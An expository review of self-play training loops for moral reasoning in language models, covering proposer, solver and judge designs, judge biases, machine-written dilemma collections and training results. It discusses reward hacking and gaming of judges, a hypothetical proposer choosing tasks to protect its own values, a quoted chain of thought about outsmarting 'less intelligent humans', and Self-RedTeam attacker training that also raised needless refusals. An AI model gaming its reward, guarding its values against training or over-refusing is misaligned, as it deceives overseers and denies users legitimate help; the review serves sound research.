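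Some early runs degenerated into what the team calls "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. To fix this, the team added a quality score from 0 to 7, which the starting model gives each exchange for things like a clear instruction and a helpful, well-organised response. The proposer and the solver both earn this score, so the proposer no longer gains simply by making the solver fail. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model also discourages meaningless strings.

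The team found that with the quality score, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely", but the reported win rates are from the end of training and don't show how long the gains lasted. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its starting version in 40.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of chat requests. The same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written requests, won 40.9%. (Ties count separately, so a model compared with itself would win about a third of the time.) When self-play began from the Alpaca-trained model, its win rate rose to 43.1% with the quality score and fell to 40.0% without it. It got worse on one group of ordinary user requests, probably because the proposer's own requests were neat and structured.

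*G-Zero* does without a judge. Its proposer writes a request and a hint, and the solver answers once without the hint. The proposer's reward is the average, over the words and word fragments in that unaided answer, of

log P(without hint) − log P(with hint)

where P is the probability that the solver gives to each one. If the hint makes the solver much less likely to write what it originally wrote, the reward is large. Hints of more than 200 characters lose reward, and so do requests worded like others in the batch. The solver then answers again with the hint, and training teaches it to prefer the hinted answer.

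In one example, the task is to write an email asking a charity to fund school art programmes, and the hint is to open with a compelling anecdote or statistic. The email written with the hint states that students who take part in the arts are four times more likely to win recognition for academic achievement. Training favours this email over the plainer one, and no step in the training loop checks the statistic.

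This reward measures how far a hint moves the solver, not whether the hint improves its answer, and that flaw is worse for ethics than for emails. A hint asking who benefits from the rationing rules would move the solver in the research station case. A hint saying that the young matter more would also move it in the ventilator case, and the system would then train it to prefer the hinted answer. G-Zero keeps only the half of its examples with the smaller shifts, which might remove the crudest hints of this kind, but it would leave plenty of milder ones, so the proposer would in effect be writing the solver's values.

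The gains were small and brief. Over two rounds, the average on seven measures of chat, instruction following and mathematics rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.8 to 43.9 for another. In an exploratory third round with the second model, the quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate examples because the solver's answers had become too short. The team attributes this partly to the proposer, which seems to have produced increasingly odd hints that shifted the solver's probabilities without being informative. The training formula also favoured shorter answers. The team warns of "value drift", in which the model comes to favour elaborate structure over helpfulness or safety, and recommends a final safety check or human checkpoints.

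### A judge that keeps learning

The longest-lasting gains come from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which retrains the judge along with the proposer and the solver. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the judge's average score for the solver's answers, minus a penalty for repetition. Badly formatted tasks get a negative reward. The system then draws a larger set of tasks and trains the solver on those with the widest spread of scores. The ventilator case would also rank high at this stage if the judge were inconsistent, because random verdicts spread the scores as widely as possible.

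Retraining a judge on its own verdicts would reinforce its biases, so Chu and colleagues train it on pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them. They rank the solver's answer above the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. They also rank an answer that the system assembled from solved subtasks above one that the solver wrote in a single pass.

These rankings are rough. Chu and colleagues had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of pairs in the first round, so most of those labels initially ranked the answers in the wrong order. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80%.

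Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving through all ten rounds. Its average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tests. R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds in the same comparison. With a frozen judge, the solver matched this progress for about three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on checkable tests and 4.4 lower on open-ended ones. Language models also graded the open-ended tests and may share some of the training judge's biases, but such biases can't explain the gains on checkable answers. A smaller model from another family improved by only about one point overall.

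It is less clear that the ranking rules would work for ethics. The solver's advantage over the proposer is its practice at producing answers this judge prefers, so the judge would partly learn preferences it already had. Breaking a dilemma into parts might help at the research station, if one part was finding out who wrote the rules. In the ventilator case, it would make the answer more thorough, covering each patient's prognosis and the hospital's policy, but the choice would be no better justified.

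G-Zero and J-Zero both include open-ended questions about ethics in the list of task types they give the proposer, but neither paper prints an example about ethics. Besides the email, the printed examples include a slogan for eco-friendly nappies, a family trip to Paris and a marketing plan for a coffee shop. The closest to a moral question is a plan for monitoring an office, with real-time tracking of occupancy. The system breaks this task into five subtasks, which include complying with European data protection law but not deciding whether the staff should be monitored at all.

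### What judges like besides good answers

Yu and colleagues measured how easily superficial features mislead a model used as a judge. They annotated 150 samples, 50 each for length, formatting and tone, and recorded how often each judge preferred the right answer. They tested each judge with and without a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The table shows scores for six of the nine judges, first without a rubric and then with one.

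| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.24 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.70 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.58 → 0.82 | 0.50 → 0.78 | 0.48 → 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.94 |
| RM-R1 (a reward model) | 0.58 → 0.78 | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.66 |

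Guessing between two answers would score 0.50, so without a rubric most of these judges did no better than chance, and some did clearly worse. The samples target known weaknesses, so these scores don't measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers. With only 50 samples per column, each figure could also easily be off by several points. But every judge improved on every type of bias when it had a rubric, which is unlikely to be due to luck.

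Training pushes a solver toward weaknesses like these, so a test built around them is a fair guide to what it might find. For dilemmas, tone is probably the most worrying weakness. An answer that mentions autonomy and proportionality in a confident, professional voice can sound wise while recommending the wrong thing. A rubric helps if it specifies the substance a good answer must include, such as who wrote the rationing rules. Someone has to write that requirement for each case, and if the proposer writes it, the rubric will omit whatever the proposer missed.

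Even with a rubric, the best average was 0.84. If a judge were wrong 16% of the time about answers to a dilemma the solver had already mastered, and its errors varied from answer to answer, Absolute Zero's formula would still give the proposer a reward of about 0.16 for posing that dilemma.

### Three kinds of gaming

It helps to distinguish three things that people might mean by a model gaming its own curriculum, because they call for different remedies.

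A proposer can earn reward by setting tasks that have no settled answer or lack a decisive fact, because the solver's scores on them stay mixed however much it practises. The ungated Python runs are strong evidence that this happens without the model intending it. Training makes whatever was rewarded before more likely. Grading the same answer again can expose the problem, since the verdicts will vary, and a strict gate removes much of it.

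Exploiting a judge's taste is harder to catch because the verdicts are stable. The solver that answered everything in Python, for example, had found a real, repeatable preference in its reward model. A useful test is to rewrite an answer in a different style, keep its substance, and see whether the grade changes. The proposer can also exploit the judge's taste. If it earns reward for low scores, as in J-Zero, it will tend toward subjects on which the judge gives good answers low scores, perhaps because the decent thing to say is short and blunt. The solver would then learn to pad its answers. Rubrics and a judge that keeps learning reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

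The remaining possibility is that a model deliberately chooses tasks that leave its values unchanged. To do this, it would have to understand that the tasks shape its values and want to keep those values as they are. Pu and colleagues' runs and the three loops without a checking program didn't test for this. The nearest evidence in this work is a chain of thought from Absolute Zero's Llama version, which included the aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Yu and colleagues warn that self-play could reinforce such reasoning when nothing supervises the intermediate steps. This is a reason to worry about what a loop might amplify, but it isn't evidence that a proposer was protecting its values. The curriculum alone probably wouldn't show whether a proposer was doing so, because one that avoided difficult moral problems on purpose could produce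 the same familiar, comfortable cases as one that drifted toward them.

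## What dilemmas language models write when asked

To tell whether training has made a proposer's dilemmas narrower or more comfortable, a developer needs to know what the model wrote before the rewards began. Those early dilemmas also limit what training can produce, because a reward can only reinforce kinds of case that the proposer writes. Several teams have had language models write large numbers of moral dilemmas, mostly to test other models. Their collections give a fair idea of what a proposer would write at first, if one separates what the model contributed from what people put in the prompt.

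### What people supplied and what the model added

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) gave the model the most freedom in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o models for "morally charged real-life scenarios" of up to 100 words and showed them four dilemmas from an earlier study as examples. The request named no topics or values. The proposer in Moral-Absolute-Zero would start from a similar prompt, with a few classic cases and a general instruction.

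The result was 40 scenarios. In four of the scenarios the paper prints, Clara finds out that her father took part in a scam on elderly people, a journalist uncovers corruption that implicates her family's business, Emma discovers that her employer is knowingly making a harmful product, and a doctor finds out that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. All four protagonists learn something and have to decide what to do about it, and three of them learn of wrongdoing that involves their family or employer. Four examples can't show how common this plot is, and the sample dilemmas in the prompt may have encouraged it. But the case of the friend with the inflated expense claims has the same plot, and the research station case is nothing like it.

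In an older collection, *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), a model also drew up the list of topics. The paper uses four conflicts of values from a 1996 book by Rushworth Kidder: truth against loyalty, individual against community, short term against long term, and justice against mercy. GPT-3.5 suggested 23 areas of life in which such conflicts arise, but many overlap. "Legal", "law enforcement" and "criminal justice" are separate entries, as are "workplace", "business" and "corporate", and one entry is "ethics". GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet then each wrote ten dilemmas for each combination of area and conflict. Of the 1,840 replies, 1,730 had the right format and an explanation that mentioned both values.

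Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, left less to the model. They needed dilemmas to test whether models can predict their own decisions, and they built a grid by hand with four dimensions:

- six conflicts, such as loyalty against truth, or letting people make mistakes against intervening for their own good
- five relationships, including strangers, close family and rivals
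- five settings (medical, corporate, civic, domestic and technological)
- five complications, such as a shortage of medicine or a choice that nobody can undo

The grid has 6 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 750 combinations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one dilemma for each. The people who designed the grid therefore determined the spread across its four dimensions, and the model supplied the characters and events.

Models can also adapt existing plots, as in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5-mini identified the central conflicts in film synopses, and GPT-5 rewrote them as 156 short dilemmas. If a synopsis had no clear conflict of values, GPT-5 had instructions to invent one. Another 151 dilemmas, about AI systems at work, came from an existing collection, and GPT-5 only made their options more concrete.

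| Collection | Fixed in advance | Left to the model | Format | Dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open request | Four example dilemmas | Topics, values and stories | Scenario without listed options | 40 |
| Kidder's conflicts | Four value conflicts | Areas of life, stories and actions | Two actions, one for each value | 1,730 |
| Hand-built grid | Conflict, relationship, setting and complication | Characters and events | Two options | 750, later cut to 196 |
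| Films and AI cases | Film plots or existing dilemmas | Choice of conflict and wording | Two options, with two alternatives added later | 307 |

Much of the variety in the larger collections comes from material outside the model, so they are weak evidence that a model given a general instruction would write equally varied dilemmas.

Even a good grid covers only what its designers chose to vary. The research station would fit easily into the hand-built grid as a medical case with scarce supplies. But the case is difficult because of who wrote the rules, and none of the grid's four dimensions covers that, so the model would have to come up with that detail itself.

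### Many of these dilemmas hardly divide the models

Nearly all models can give the same answer to a dilemma even when it sets two respectable values against each other. When Yuan and colleagues gave language models their collection of dilemmas, the models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time, the long term over the short term 84% of the time, and the community over the individual 72% of the time. The paper also reports a 68% preference between justice and mercy, but is inconsistent about which one the models preferred. These figures leave out the least consistent models and cover only dilemmas on which a model made the same choice under four phrasings of the question, so they overstate how settled the models were. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

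Still, 93% is lopsided for a category whose dilemmas are supposed to have two right answers. In one printed example, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife and can either urge him to confess or keep his secret. A solver would probably choose urging confession on every attempt, and if the judge agreed, the proposer would earn no reward. The stock plot of discovered wrongdoing could therefore stop earning reward early in training. The proposer would then have to find another plot or complicate this one until the solver's answers differed, as with the nurse whose colleague is also her landlord.

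### A filter that selects for controversy

Naphade and colleagues used a panel of models to find dilemmas without a near-consensus answer. This is a small working example of selecting moral cases for disagreement, although no model was trained on the selected dilemmas.

The panel consisted of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each judge read a dilemma and gave its probabilities of choosing option A and option B. The team repeated this five times per judge and averaged the answers. Call the three averaged distributions P, Q and R, and their mean M. The controversy score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

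[KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M) + KL(R‖M)] / 3

Here KL(P‖M) is the sum, over the two options, of P × log(P/M). It measures how far one judge's probabilities are from the panel's average. The score is zero when all three judges give the same probabilities and rises as their probabilities diverge. The filter kept a dilemma if its score was above 0.2.

Some invented panels show what this selects. The scores use base-2 logarithms; natural logarithms would make them about 30% smaller but wouldn't change the decisions.

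| Three judges' probabilities of choosing A | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | Discard |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | Discard |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.08 | Discard |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.35 | Keep |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.48 | Keep |

The second row matters most. If all three judges are completely torn over the ventilator case, the filter drops it, just as it would drop a case with an obvious answer. The filter keeps it only if some judges firmly favour the younger patient and others firmly favour the one who arrived first. Such disagreement may reflect a real moral controversy, but it may also reflect differences in how three companies trained their models, or a badly written story that the judges understood differently. One of the judges had also written the dilemmas.

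Of the 750 dilemmas, 196 (26%) passed. The grid's designers chose every conflict to create uncertainty, so it is striking that almost three quarters failed. Some of the other 554 may still have been hard, because shared doubt would also have removed a dilemma. The paper gives no breakdown by conflict, relationship or setting.

A breakdown would be useful, because the filter may have undone the balance that the grid created. If today's models also usually choose truth over loyalty, the filter would have removed more of the dilemmas between those two values than of the others. A reward for disagreement could unbalance a proposer's curriculum in the same way, even if the proposer were prompted for every cell of the grid equally often.

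A gate that kept pseudo-labels reliable would admit a dilemma when independent judges agree on the answer. The controversy filter does nearly the opposite, so a developer who used it to make a curriculum challenging would collect the dilemmas for which a training loop has the least trustworthy labels.

### The answer may be missing from the list

Most of these prompts ask for exactly two options, which makes scoring easy but can also make a case look harder than it is.

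Choi and colleagues tested this by adding two alternatives to each of their 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something from both original options. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a new person or principle. Suppose the original options at the research station were to follow the rationing rules or ignore them. A compromise might apply the rules to everyone except the person who wrote them, and let the rest of the crew decide that person's share. A reframed answer might hand the decision to a doctor reachable by radio.

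Five people judged each dilemma, choosing among the two original options and two added alternatives. In about 61% of cases, the group's answer was one of the added alternatives. This is a problem for self-play with two-option dilemmas. The solver's answers might split evenly because both options are poor, and the proposer would then earn a high reward for leaving out a good one. Further practice would teach the solver to pick between two inferior answers. In safety and security dilemmas, though, people rarely chose either alternative, so two options may be a fair format for emergencies.

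Model judges may favor answers written by models. In the same experiment, people had written the alternatives for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 had written them for the other 143. Human judges chose an alternative at almost the same rate in both groups, 60% and 62%. The 15 language models chose one 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The dilemmas differed between the groups, which may explain part of the gap. But human judges showed almost no gap on the same dilemmas, so a likely explanation is that models share a taste for the kind of alternative GPT-5 writes. A judge with that taste would be generous to the solver's answers, and in Moral-Absolute-Zero to the proposer's reference answers as well.

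The wording of the prompt also affected what the models chose. The main prompt told them to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and likely to resolve the conflict, which favours compromises. With a neutral prompt, all 12 models tested chose the alternatives less often. GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 62%, and GPT-4o's from 56% to 46%.

Models seem to write two-option dilemmas because of the prompts, not because they can't think of a third option. In paired comparisons, human raters preferred GPT-5's compromises overall 58% of the time and human-written ones 29% of the time. For reframed answers, the figures were 68% and 24%. However, the raters found GPT-5's proposals less feasible than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so an elegant third option may not always be practical.

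### Checking that the duties conflict

Some machine-written dilemmas fail in a more basic way, because a person could do both things. *Consistency Is Not Validity* measured how often this happens. Besides the dilemmas from novels, the study had a model generate dilemmas without a literary source and ran the first 130 of these through the logic solver Z3.

A dilemma passed if its premise allowed either duty alone but not both together. Of the 130 dilemmas, 101 (77.7%) passed. Another 20 (15.4%) failed because the duties were compatible. Seven of those had an empty premise, so the fault may lie in the translation into logic rather than the story. The remaining nine had faulty encodings, mostly because the premise stated a fact that one of the duties denied. Dilemmas from novels had a higher pass rate (84%), but with samples of this size the difference could be chance.

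The last kind of error is easy to make. The prompt for extracting dilemmas from novels includes a worked example about a man who steals bread for a starving child. The premise is that he has stolen the bread, and the second duty is that the bread not be stolen. That duty is already impossible to fulfill, so the example would fail the test it was meant to illustrate.

A dilemma can also pass the solver's check and still have an easy way out. That same prompt advises the model to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible and suggests writing them as a statement and its negation. Any two duties written that way will conflict, even if the story leaves a way to satisfy both. In the bread story, the man might beg or ask the baker for credit, unless the premise rules this out. The solver checks only the options that the model wrote into the formulas, whereas the people in the experiment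 with four choices could see a way around many of the conflicts. The true share of generated dilemmas with an easy way out is therefore probably higher than 15%.

### How varied the dilemmas are

Counting dilemmas says little about variety, since a hundred trolley problems are still roughly one problem. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct items a collection is worth. An embedding model first turns each text into a list of numbers, from which a program calculates the similarity of every pair, with 1 meaning identical. These values form a table with n rows and n columns for n texts. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1. The score is

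exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all n texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two texts have anything in common, all the eigenvalues are equal and the score is n. Two dilemmas with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38, so the second adds about two-fifths of a new dilemma. Embedding models give different similarities for the same texts, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same model.

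*Consistency Is Not Validity* compared 25 generated dilemmas with 25 from novels:

| Measure | Generated | From novels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendi score, first embedding model | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Vendi score, second embedding model | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Vendi score, third embedding model | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Distinct values named | 31 | 25 |

The generated dilemmas were more varied than those from the novels in every row. The novels scored slightly higher on another measure, effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the texts vary in, but the margins of error overlapped. By these measures, dilemmas a model makes up are about as varied as those it finds in literature.

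That is mildly encouraging, but the novels are a weak standard of comparison. There are only four, all from the nineteenth century, and *Les Misérables* supplied 88 of the 185 dilemmas in the full pool. Compassion is one of the competing values in 41 of them. Recurring characters and period detail would also make the texts look alike to an embedding model. More importantly, 25 dilemmas are too few to show when a model starts to repeat itself. The 1,000 general questions that Yu and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V4 had only as much variety as about 12 distinct ones, and a proposer would write many thousands of cases.

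### Why a chatbot starts from a narrow range

Part of this narrowness comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity across the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers published a copy from each training stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. The average Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers in a set, fell from about 3.4 for the raw model to about 1.8 after the full training.

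On writing stories from a prompt, the task most like writing dilemmas, the score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the raw model's more than 97% of the time. The wording also became more varied, while the content became less so. For one version of the model, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reworded mathematics questions in R-Zero show the same pattern, but here it was present before any self-play began.

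The training data seems to determine when a model loses variety. One version, built for step-by-step reasoning, first learned to imitate answers from only two other models and lost 62% of its variety in meaning at that stage. Another version, trained on a broader mix of sources, was 38% below the raw model after the imitation stage and lost a further 23 percentage points when it trained on preferences between answers. Both ended up with little more than a third of the raw model's variety. The reasoning version's losses were among the largest on questions about contested values, including 78% on one set of prompts. Turning off its visible reasoning didn't restore the variety.

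Models that skipped these stages and went straight from raw text to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average. But they solved only between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning model. A developer choosing a model to propose dilemmas may therefore face a trade-off between variety and competence.

Karouzos and colleagues measured repeated answers to the same prompt, which differ somewhat from what a proposer writes. Absolute Zero's proposer, for example, sees some of its earlier tasks and is told to write something different, which should increase variety. The results also come from small versions of a single model family. But they make it likely that a chatbot's first dilemmas would cluster around a few plots before any reward narrowed them further.

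### Which serious cases are scarce

There is little data on serious cases. The clearest evidence comes from the film dilemmas of Choi and colleagues, which they sorted into eight moral categories. Honesty, privacy, autonomy and fairness were more common than safety and security. The case of the man hunting for his former wife would presumably belong to one of the less common categories. Among the AI dilemmas, the largest groups were business, healthcare and education.

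The shortage may come from the researchers' review rather than from the model. They checked the generated scenarios by hand and removed those with unnecessarily severe violent, hateful or discriminatory content. That rule is reasonable for a public dataset, but in a training curriculum it could remove some of the cases in which a wrong answer does the most harm, as the keyword filter in Moral-Absolute-Zero might.

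The grids create other gaps. War is not one of the five settings in Naphade and colleagues' design, so it would appear only if Gemini introduced it. In the 2024 collection, "military" was one of the 23 areas GPT-3.5 suggested, so it accounted for 80 of the 1,840 requests. None of these studies reports how many of its dilemmas put someone's life at risk, the first figure a developer worried about grave cases would want.

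These collections also cannot show whether their mix of topics is wrong for the people who use chatbots, because their cases come from prompts, plots and novels, and none from conversations in which someone asked a chatbot for help. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real situations are often far more complex than their scenarios. A large share of honesty dilemmas may reflect a habit of the models or roughly match what people ask about.

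## Training runs that come closest to moral self-play

Researchers built most of those collections to test models, but a few teams have gone on to train models. Some trained a model on moral dilemmas, and others had a model write the problems it then practised on. No published run found so far does both. The runs on dilemmas show how practice affects moral judgment when nobody can mark the answers. The runs with self-written problems, which deal with safety or general requests, show how much the problems a model writes differ from the examples it starts with.

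### Rewarding good arguments instead of right answers

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports the most direct test. It starts from the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. If so, training doesn't need correct verdicts, because a judge can compare two arguments about the ventilator case without knowing which patient should get the ventilator.

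The team trained on the 156 dilemmas from novels that had passed the logic solver's check. They combined each one with five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts. The model had to resolve each dilemma strictly through the assigned framework. Training repeated these steps:

1. A small version of Google's Gemma 4, with about 4 billion effective parameters, writes eight answers to a prompt. Each has private reasoning followed by a visible answer.
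2. The same model compares the visible answers in pairs. It considers 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion, and then picks the better answer overall.
3. It judges all 28 pairs in both orders, which makes 56 judgments per prompt. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
4. A formula turns the results into a strength s for each answer. Answer i beats answer j with probability e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ)), where ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. With ν = 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie the rest.
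5. Answers longer than the group's average lose some reward. The update then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average of the other seven. It acts only on the visible answers.

The judge was reasonably good at comparing arguments. On 15,000 pairs that people had rated, it gave the same verdict about two-thirds of the time regardless of which argument came first. In those cases it agreed with people 78.5% of the time, and 93% of the time when people strongly preferred one argument. But nobody checked its verdicts on the model's own answers.

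### Firmer verdicts without better judgment

Training changed the model's style. On its second pass through the dilemmas, the model used "must" and "should" much more often than on its first, and "because" and "though" less often. Of the language features the team measured, "must" and "should" were most strongly linked to reward. The shift appeared under all five frameworks, so the model had learned a way of talking rather than a moral doctrine.

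Its answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, despite the penalty on length. The penalty compared each answer only with the other seven in its group, so it couldn't stop all eight from growing together. R-Zero's repetition penalty failed in a similar way, because it covered only the current batch.

The team then tested the model on three benchmarks that it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
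| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row comes from ambiguous dilemmas, and the next three from everyday requests for advice. For the third row, the model read two accounts of each conflict, one from each side. A model that agrees with the narrator both times isn't judging who was right.

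The model scored its own answers for indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. A larger model rescored the same answers and found changes in the same directions, but its scores for accepting the user's framing were far higher, at 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The direction of the changes is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

Swapping the options tests whether something irrelevant affects the verdict, but not whether the verdict rests on the right considerations. A model that always gives the ventilator to the younger patient passes, and so does one that always gives it to whoever arrived first. Similarly, if the man with the inflated expense claims asks for advice himself and describes the claims as money his employer owes him, a model that accepts this description may give him the same confident answer in whatever order he lists his options.

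The team suggests that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to start from is the one the user supplies. They did not test this during training, but a prompting experiment is consistent with it. When they gave the untrained model four chosen examples to imitate, order-dependent verdicts fell to 2.1% and siding with the narrator fell to 26.8%, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. Four random examples reduced order-dependent verdicts to 4.3%, a lower rate than a 24-hour training run achieved, but raised acceptance of the framing to 81.4%.

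The gain in consistency didn't extend to the model's other role, judging human-written arguments. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. On the pairs where its preference didn't depend on order either before or after training, its accuracy barely changed.

If a training loop scores answers by majority vote, a solver that gives firmer verdicts would appear to have mastered the dilemmas. Agreement between repeated attempts is not quite the same as stability under reordering, but a model that has learned to commit to a verdict would probably show both. The proposer would then receive less reward for each dilemma and move on to others, even if the solver had only learned to sound sure.

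### What synthetic dilemmas changed

The team also trained a copy of the model on dilemmas that a language model had invented without drawing on a novel. This copy was about as consistent as the first when the order of the options changed, and it picked up most of the same style almost as strongly. The style therefore came mainly from the judge's preferences rather than from nineteenth-century prose.

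The copy trained on synthetic dilemmas sided with the narrator 4.6 percentage points more often than the one trained on novels, and gave indirect advice 5.6 points more often. By the team's rule, only the second difference counts as an effect of the synthetic material. A third copy, trained on the novels but with updates also applied to its private reasoning, also sided with the narrator more often than the first.

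This is mildly encouraging for self-play, since training on model-written dilemmas had nearly the same effect as training on literary ones, though the result was poor in both cases. The evidence is also thin, because the team trained only one small model, once per setting. The model always judged itself, and a fixed or stronger judge might have led to different results. The training also had no proposer, since the dilemmas stayed the same throughout and nothing rewarded a model for choosing them.

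### Settling the verdict in advance or by negotiation

*MoralReason*, by contrast, used fixed cases and fixed verdicts. It started with 680 ambiguous scenarios that people had checked. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the action that each of three frameworks would favour. *MoralReason* kept the 171 scenarios on which the frameworks disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. The model being trained earned 3 points for the framework's action and lost 1 for the other action or 3 for an unclear answer. It could earn up to 2 more by using the framework's vocabulary.

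On a scale from 0 to 1, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the duty-based score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics never raised that score above its starting value of 0.586. The scale can magnify differences between frameworks, and each result is the model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training. Training on 119 cases was still enough to change how a model decided cases it had not seen.

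Fixed data also lets people see what a model will learn from. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and the utilitarian label is to kill him. A person can read all 171 scenarios and remove that label, but could hardly check the 200,000 or so steps planned for Moral-Absolute-Zero. Fixed data can still leave out serious cases. Keeping only scenarios on which the three frameworks disagreed removed one about a police officer facing an armed abuser who threatens to kill his victim, because all three favoured shooting the abuser.

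*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to resolve moral dilemmas by negotiating with a copy of itself. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the 1,100 dilemmas beforehand: 30% are high-stakes professional cases, 40% are conflicts in relationships and 30% are questions of everyday etiquette. In one, a young parent and an elderly scientist need the same ventilator. The two copies take opposing outlooks, such as following protocol and improvising, and have seven rounds to agree on a plan. GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed and scores the plan from 0 to 5 for how well it promotes knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A failed negotiation scores zero.

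The share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97% over training. A separate judge preferred the trained model's way of resolving conflicts to the starting model's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on how the models generated text. A model trained for the same four qualities without negotiation won about 40%, so practice at bargaining seems to have helped. But the best of the eight plans for a dilemma reached top marks early in training. Anantaprayoon and colleagues take this as a sign that some dilemmas were too easy.

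In one printed case, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model recommends guiding the client to come forward voluntarily and says this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", even though the client may refuse. The judge nevertheless preferred this answer to the starting model's, which it criticized for overpromising exoneration. Rewarding agreement probably encourages such painless solutions. The team warns that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise.

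### Safety training with a model as its own attacker

Safety is the area closest to ethics in which a model has written its own problems and earned reward for them. The model plays both an attacker, which writes requests designed to draw out harmful answers, and a defender, which has to handle them safely. Other self-play work calls these roles the proposer and the solver.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, call their version Self-RedTeam. Their main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its safety training removed. The attacker starts each round with one of 26,000 seed requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar to the harmful ones. It rewrites a harmful seed to disguise its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious.

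A classifier then decides whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for harmless responses, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward for each of these is the exact opposite. The attacker also gains reward if the rewritten request stays harmful or harmless, as its seed was, and loses reward if that changes.

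The table compares the starting model with one trained on fixed attacks and one trained by self-play. Both trained models also practised ordinary conversation.

| Test | Starting model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disguised harmful requests that succeed, first test set | 99% | 43% | 24% |
| Disguised harmful requests that succeed, second test set | 48% | 25% | 14% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 99% | 89% | 81% |

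Self-play made the stripped model a more robust defender, but also made it refuse needlessly more often. In later tests on four ordinary chat models, self-play also made attacks spread over several turns less successful, although training had not included such attacks. The attack success rate fell from 76% to 42% for a Llama model, but only from 88% to 80% for one of the Qwen models.

Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained against a defender that never changed, it repeated a few patterns and kept writing about disinformation campaigns whatever the seed. Only about half its requests matched their seeds in being harmful or harmless, roughly the rate expected if it ignored the seeds. Attacks from self-play were 21.8% more diverse by a measure based on meaning.

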